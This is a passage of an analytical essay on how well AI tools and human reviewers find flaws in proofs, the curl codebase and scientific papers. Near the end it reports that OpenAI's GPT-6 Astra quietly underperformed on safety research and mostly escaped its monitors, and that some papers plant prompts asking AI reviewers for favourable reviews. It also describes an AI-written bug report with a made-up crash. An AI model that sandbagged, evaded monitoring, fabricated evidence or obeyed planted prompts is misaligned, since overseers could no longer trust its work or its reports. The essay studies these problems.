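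If each of the 12 checks had independently had a 25% chance of finding the mistake, the chance of all 12 missing it would have been only 3%. More likely, reviewers who read the proof in the usual way were all bad at finding this particular mistake. OSVerify found it with an older model, so how a reviewer searches may matter as much as how strong the model is. However, one success isn't enough to tell whether OSVerify's method, extra computing or luck made the difference.

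Most of this evidence comes from OSVerify's developers. Liu helped write the OSVerify paper, the Manin paper and the notes that describe these cases. Experts confirmed the mistakes in the OpenAI preprints, so there is little doubt that they are real. But developers have less reason to publicise cases where an ordinary reviewer caught something their tool missed.

### Old flaws in heavily tested software

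Billions of devices use curl, a program and software library for transferring data over networks. Its developers review the code, run many automated tests and constantly feed it malformed inputs to see whether it fails. Outside auditors have also examined it several times. In 2026, AI tools still found many bugs in it that an attacker could exploit.

In the blog post *A curl audit by Aisle*, Daniel Stenberg (2026), who founded curl and leads its development, credits the security company AISLE with 35 published vulnerabilities over about a year, more than any other person or group has found. AISLE's engineers used AI tools, and their audit was curl's fifth external one. AISLE (2026) says its June discoveries included the oldest security issue ever reported in curl, which every earlier review of that code had missed.

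Other AI tools found much less. In May, Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) reported that Mythos, a model Anthropic had promoted for its ability to find security flaws, had found one vulnerability in curl. Mythos had reported five findings. According to ThreatCluster's account of the post, the curl team judged three of the other four to be false alarms, because the documentation already described the behaviour, and one to be an ordinary bug.

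In late August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that Codex Security, an OpenAI tool, showed an empty list. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) recounts that AISLE then ran its own system, submitted 29 reports by the next day, and found six vulnerabilities within days. Fort works for AISLE and has a reason to advertise this, but Stenberg's public posts confirm both the empty results and the 29 reports. Mythos and Codex Security had run out of flaws they could find, but a different tool could still find more.

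In November, Anthropic's own OSS Scanner, a service that checks open-source software, sent the project 45 more claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports the maintainers' initial verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Of the 45 vulnerabilities the scanner reported, five were real, 36 were bugs but not vulnerabilities, and four were not bugs at all. The false alarm rate was therefore 9% for a user looking for bugs and 89% for a user looking only for vulnerabilities. The maintainers had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so they might have accepted some of the 36 bugs as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

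The completely wrong report recommended a patch that would have replaced correct code in curl with a version containing the very vulnerability the report warned about.

### Why a reproducible crash settles a dispute

Until early 2026, many of the AI-written reports sent to curl were worthless. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, examines one in which the crash, the function blamed for it, and the debugging output were all made up. The volume of such reports was one reason the project stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports on February 1.

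A maintainer can't tell from the writing whether a report like this is true, because confident, detailed prose is as easy to generate for an imaginary flaw as for a real one. The maintainer has to work through the code. A *reproducer*, a small program or input that triggers the problem, makes this much easier because the maintainer can run it on their own copy of curl. If curl crashes, it has a bug, even if the reporter explained the cause badly or has a history of false reports. If nothing happens, the maintainer can ask for a reproducer that works. The invented debugging session only described a crash, so the maintainer had nothing to run.

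A failed reproducer is weaker evidence against a bug than a working one is for it, because the bug may appear only with certain settings or on certain systems. Even when a reproducer causes a crash, someone has to judge whether an attacker could cause it in real use and what they would gain before calling it a vulnerability. Maintainers and reporters often disagree about this. Stenberg thinks AI tools are still bad at distinguishing bugs from vulnerabilities, and that human reporters are too.

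AI tools have also made reproducers easier to write. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) says that this used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work and now takes a prompt or two. He also says that worthless reports had practically disappeared since the spring, although every recent report involved AI to some extent. In April, about 15 to 16% of reports described confirmed vulnerabilities, roughly the same level as before AI-written reports became common, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). In an informal poll, people from many other projects, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel, reported similar trends.

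Better reports did not reduce the maintainers' workload. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, Stenberg (2025) describes a team of seven who received three or four reports a week and took from hours to several days to assess each one. By April 2026 the reports were arriving about twice as fast. At seven reports a week and one working day each, assessing them would need more than one full-time person. A true report also takes more work than a false one because it needs a severity rating and a fix. By October, the maintainers were so overloaded that they decided to handle less serious reports in public, where anyone could help (Stenberg, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, 2026).

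So people can often confirm a flaw much faster than they could have found it, as claim (a) predicts, and still fall behind if AI tools find flaws faster than people can confirm them. The same seems to be happening on a larger scale. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings that Anthropic had recorded by November. Only 7,349 of them were public, and 217 were marked as fixed. Another 1,654 were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. Maintainers may have fixed more flaws than were recorded, but a large backlog seems certain.

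Leaving some of these bugs unfixed may do little harm. Stenberg notes that AI tools tend to find problems that no user has run into. A program can contain hundreds of such bugs and still work almost all the time. The rarity of a bug is less reassuring when it is a vulnerability, because an attacker will deliberately create the conditions that ordinary users never meet.

### Reviews of scientific papers

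Most scientific criticisms can't be confirmed by anything like a software crash, so checking them takes expert judgement. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, published in May 2026, Kim, Yoon and colleagues asked 45 scientists to assess 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The work took 469 hours. The scientists first judged whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they judged whether it mattered, and if it mattered at least a little, whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

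The best AI reviewer, based on GPT-5.2, scored 60.0% on a measure that combined all three judgements, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. Reviewers based on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the top-rated human reviewers. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated humans, but their correct criticisms were more often important and well supported.

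The comparison favours the AI reviewers in one respect, because their instructions limited them to five criticisms per paper, and a reviewer who can make only a few will usually leave out the weakest. The AI reviews contained 4.2 criticisms on average, and the human reviews 8.8. If the combined score is roughly the share of criticisms that were good, an average-length AI review would contain about 2.5 good criticisms, and an average-length human review, at the top-rated reviewers' standard, about 4.2. An author who wants to know everything that is wrong with a paper might therefore learn more from the human review.

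About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms had no counterpart in any human review. But AI reviewers also raised the same points as one another more often than people did. Kim and colleagues found an overlap of 21% between pairs of AI reviewers and 3% between pairs of people. A second AI reviewer would therefore probably add fewer new points than a second person.

Running an author's code can settle part of a scientific dispute. A paper about simulating molecules relied on a calculation that fails if two of its inputs are too similar. An AI reviewer quoted the relevant lines of the code, ran the calculation on such inputs and got an error. This test, which the authors could repeat, showed that the code could fail, but not that the failure had affected any result in the paper. Showing that would take evidence from the simulations the authors had actually run, just as showing that a crash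 in curl is a vulnerability takes more evidence than the crash itself.

Most of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms came from misunderstanding a subfield's customary methods, losing track of material in long papers and their supplements, or exaggerating minor issues. The OSS Scanner also tended to exaggerate, labeling ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities.

Kim and colleagues measured how good the criticisms were but did not try to measure how many flaws the reviewers missed. Nobody had a complete list of the flaws in the 82 papers. All the papers were eventually published, so the study can't show whether AI reviewers would recognise a paper that should be rejected.

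Conferences have started to use AI reviewers on a much larger scale. Kim and colleagues mention that the artificial intelligence conference AAAI-26 produced AI reviews for all 22,977 submissions to its main track. To find out whether the reviews made the accepted papers more reliable, someone would have to check those papers again later.

Comparing AI reviewers' verdicts with human decisions would not answer that question either. In the NeurIPS experiments with two committees, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. An AI reviewer that disagreed with one committee that often would only match the disagreement between the two committees, and the decisions alone would not show whether the AI or the committee had noticed more flaws.

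Retraction Watch reports that some published papers contain prompts asking AI reviewers for a favourable review. If the prompts work, AI reviewers will do worse on these papers than their record on ordinary papers suggests.

### Favourable conclusions about AI safety

Reviewers can agree with a conclusion and still find the case for it weak. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

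This resembles the mathematical cases in which a theorem was probably true but the published proof did not establish it. Unlike the truth of a theorem, though, the level of risk can change. If the risk is low because the models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the conclusion becomes less secure with each more capable model. Someone who remembers only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not know this.

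METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A reader who found no fault with the public version would have drawn a more favourable conclusion than the full evidence supported.

In November, OpenAI reported a kind of flaw that is even harder for reviewers to point to. Its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and the company's monitors mostly missed it. A monitor can't tell from a single piece of work how much better the model could have done. OpenAI measured the difference by giving the model similar tasks, some presented as safety research and some as research into making AI more capable. This comparison can show that a model holds back on a group of tasks, but not which pieces of work suffered.

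### Why these cases don't give a rate

The number of errors found later depends heavily on how hard people look for them. Suppose two journals each publish 1,000 papers, 100 of which are flawed. Researchers re-examine 50 papers from the first journal and 500 from the second, and recognise 80% of the flawed papers they examine. On average, they will find four flawed papers in the first journal and 40 in the second, although the two journals are equally reliable. Similarly, the record number of vulnerabilities found in curl in 2026 doesn't mean that it is less secure than programs that people have searched less thoroughly.

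Flaws discovered after a review can prove that it missed something, and they give a minimum for the number of flawed works it passed. To calculate the missed-flaw rate, researchers would also need to know how many passed works have undiscovered flaws and how many flawed works the review rejected. The last number is hard to find because rejected papers often stay unpublished, and programmers usually fix the bugs they find in review before anyone else sees them.

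The cases people write about are also unusual. A proof that passes 12 reviews and then turns out to contain a mistake is worth describing in an appendix, while a sound proof that passes 13 attracts no attention. A collection of these cases would make reviews look less reliable than they are. But nobody writes about flaws that every reviewer overlooks, which makes reviews look more reliable. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

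Stenberg says that curl now receives very detailed duplicate reports because several people run the same tools. Such similar searches tend to find the same flaws, so a capture-recapture estimate, which infers the total number of flaws from the overlap between searches, would be too low.

A better approach is to check a random sample of published works, all in the same way. Automated checkers make this practical. For example, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues built one with GPT-5 to look systematically for mistakes in published AI papers (*To Err Is Human*, 2025). Experts would still have to confirm the mistakes it reports, and researchers could estimate roughly how many it misses by planting errors in papers.
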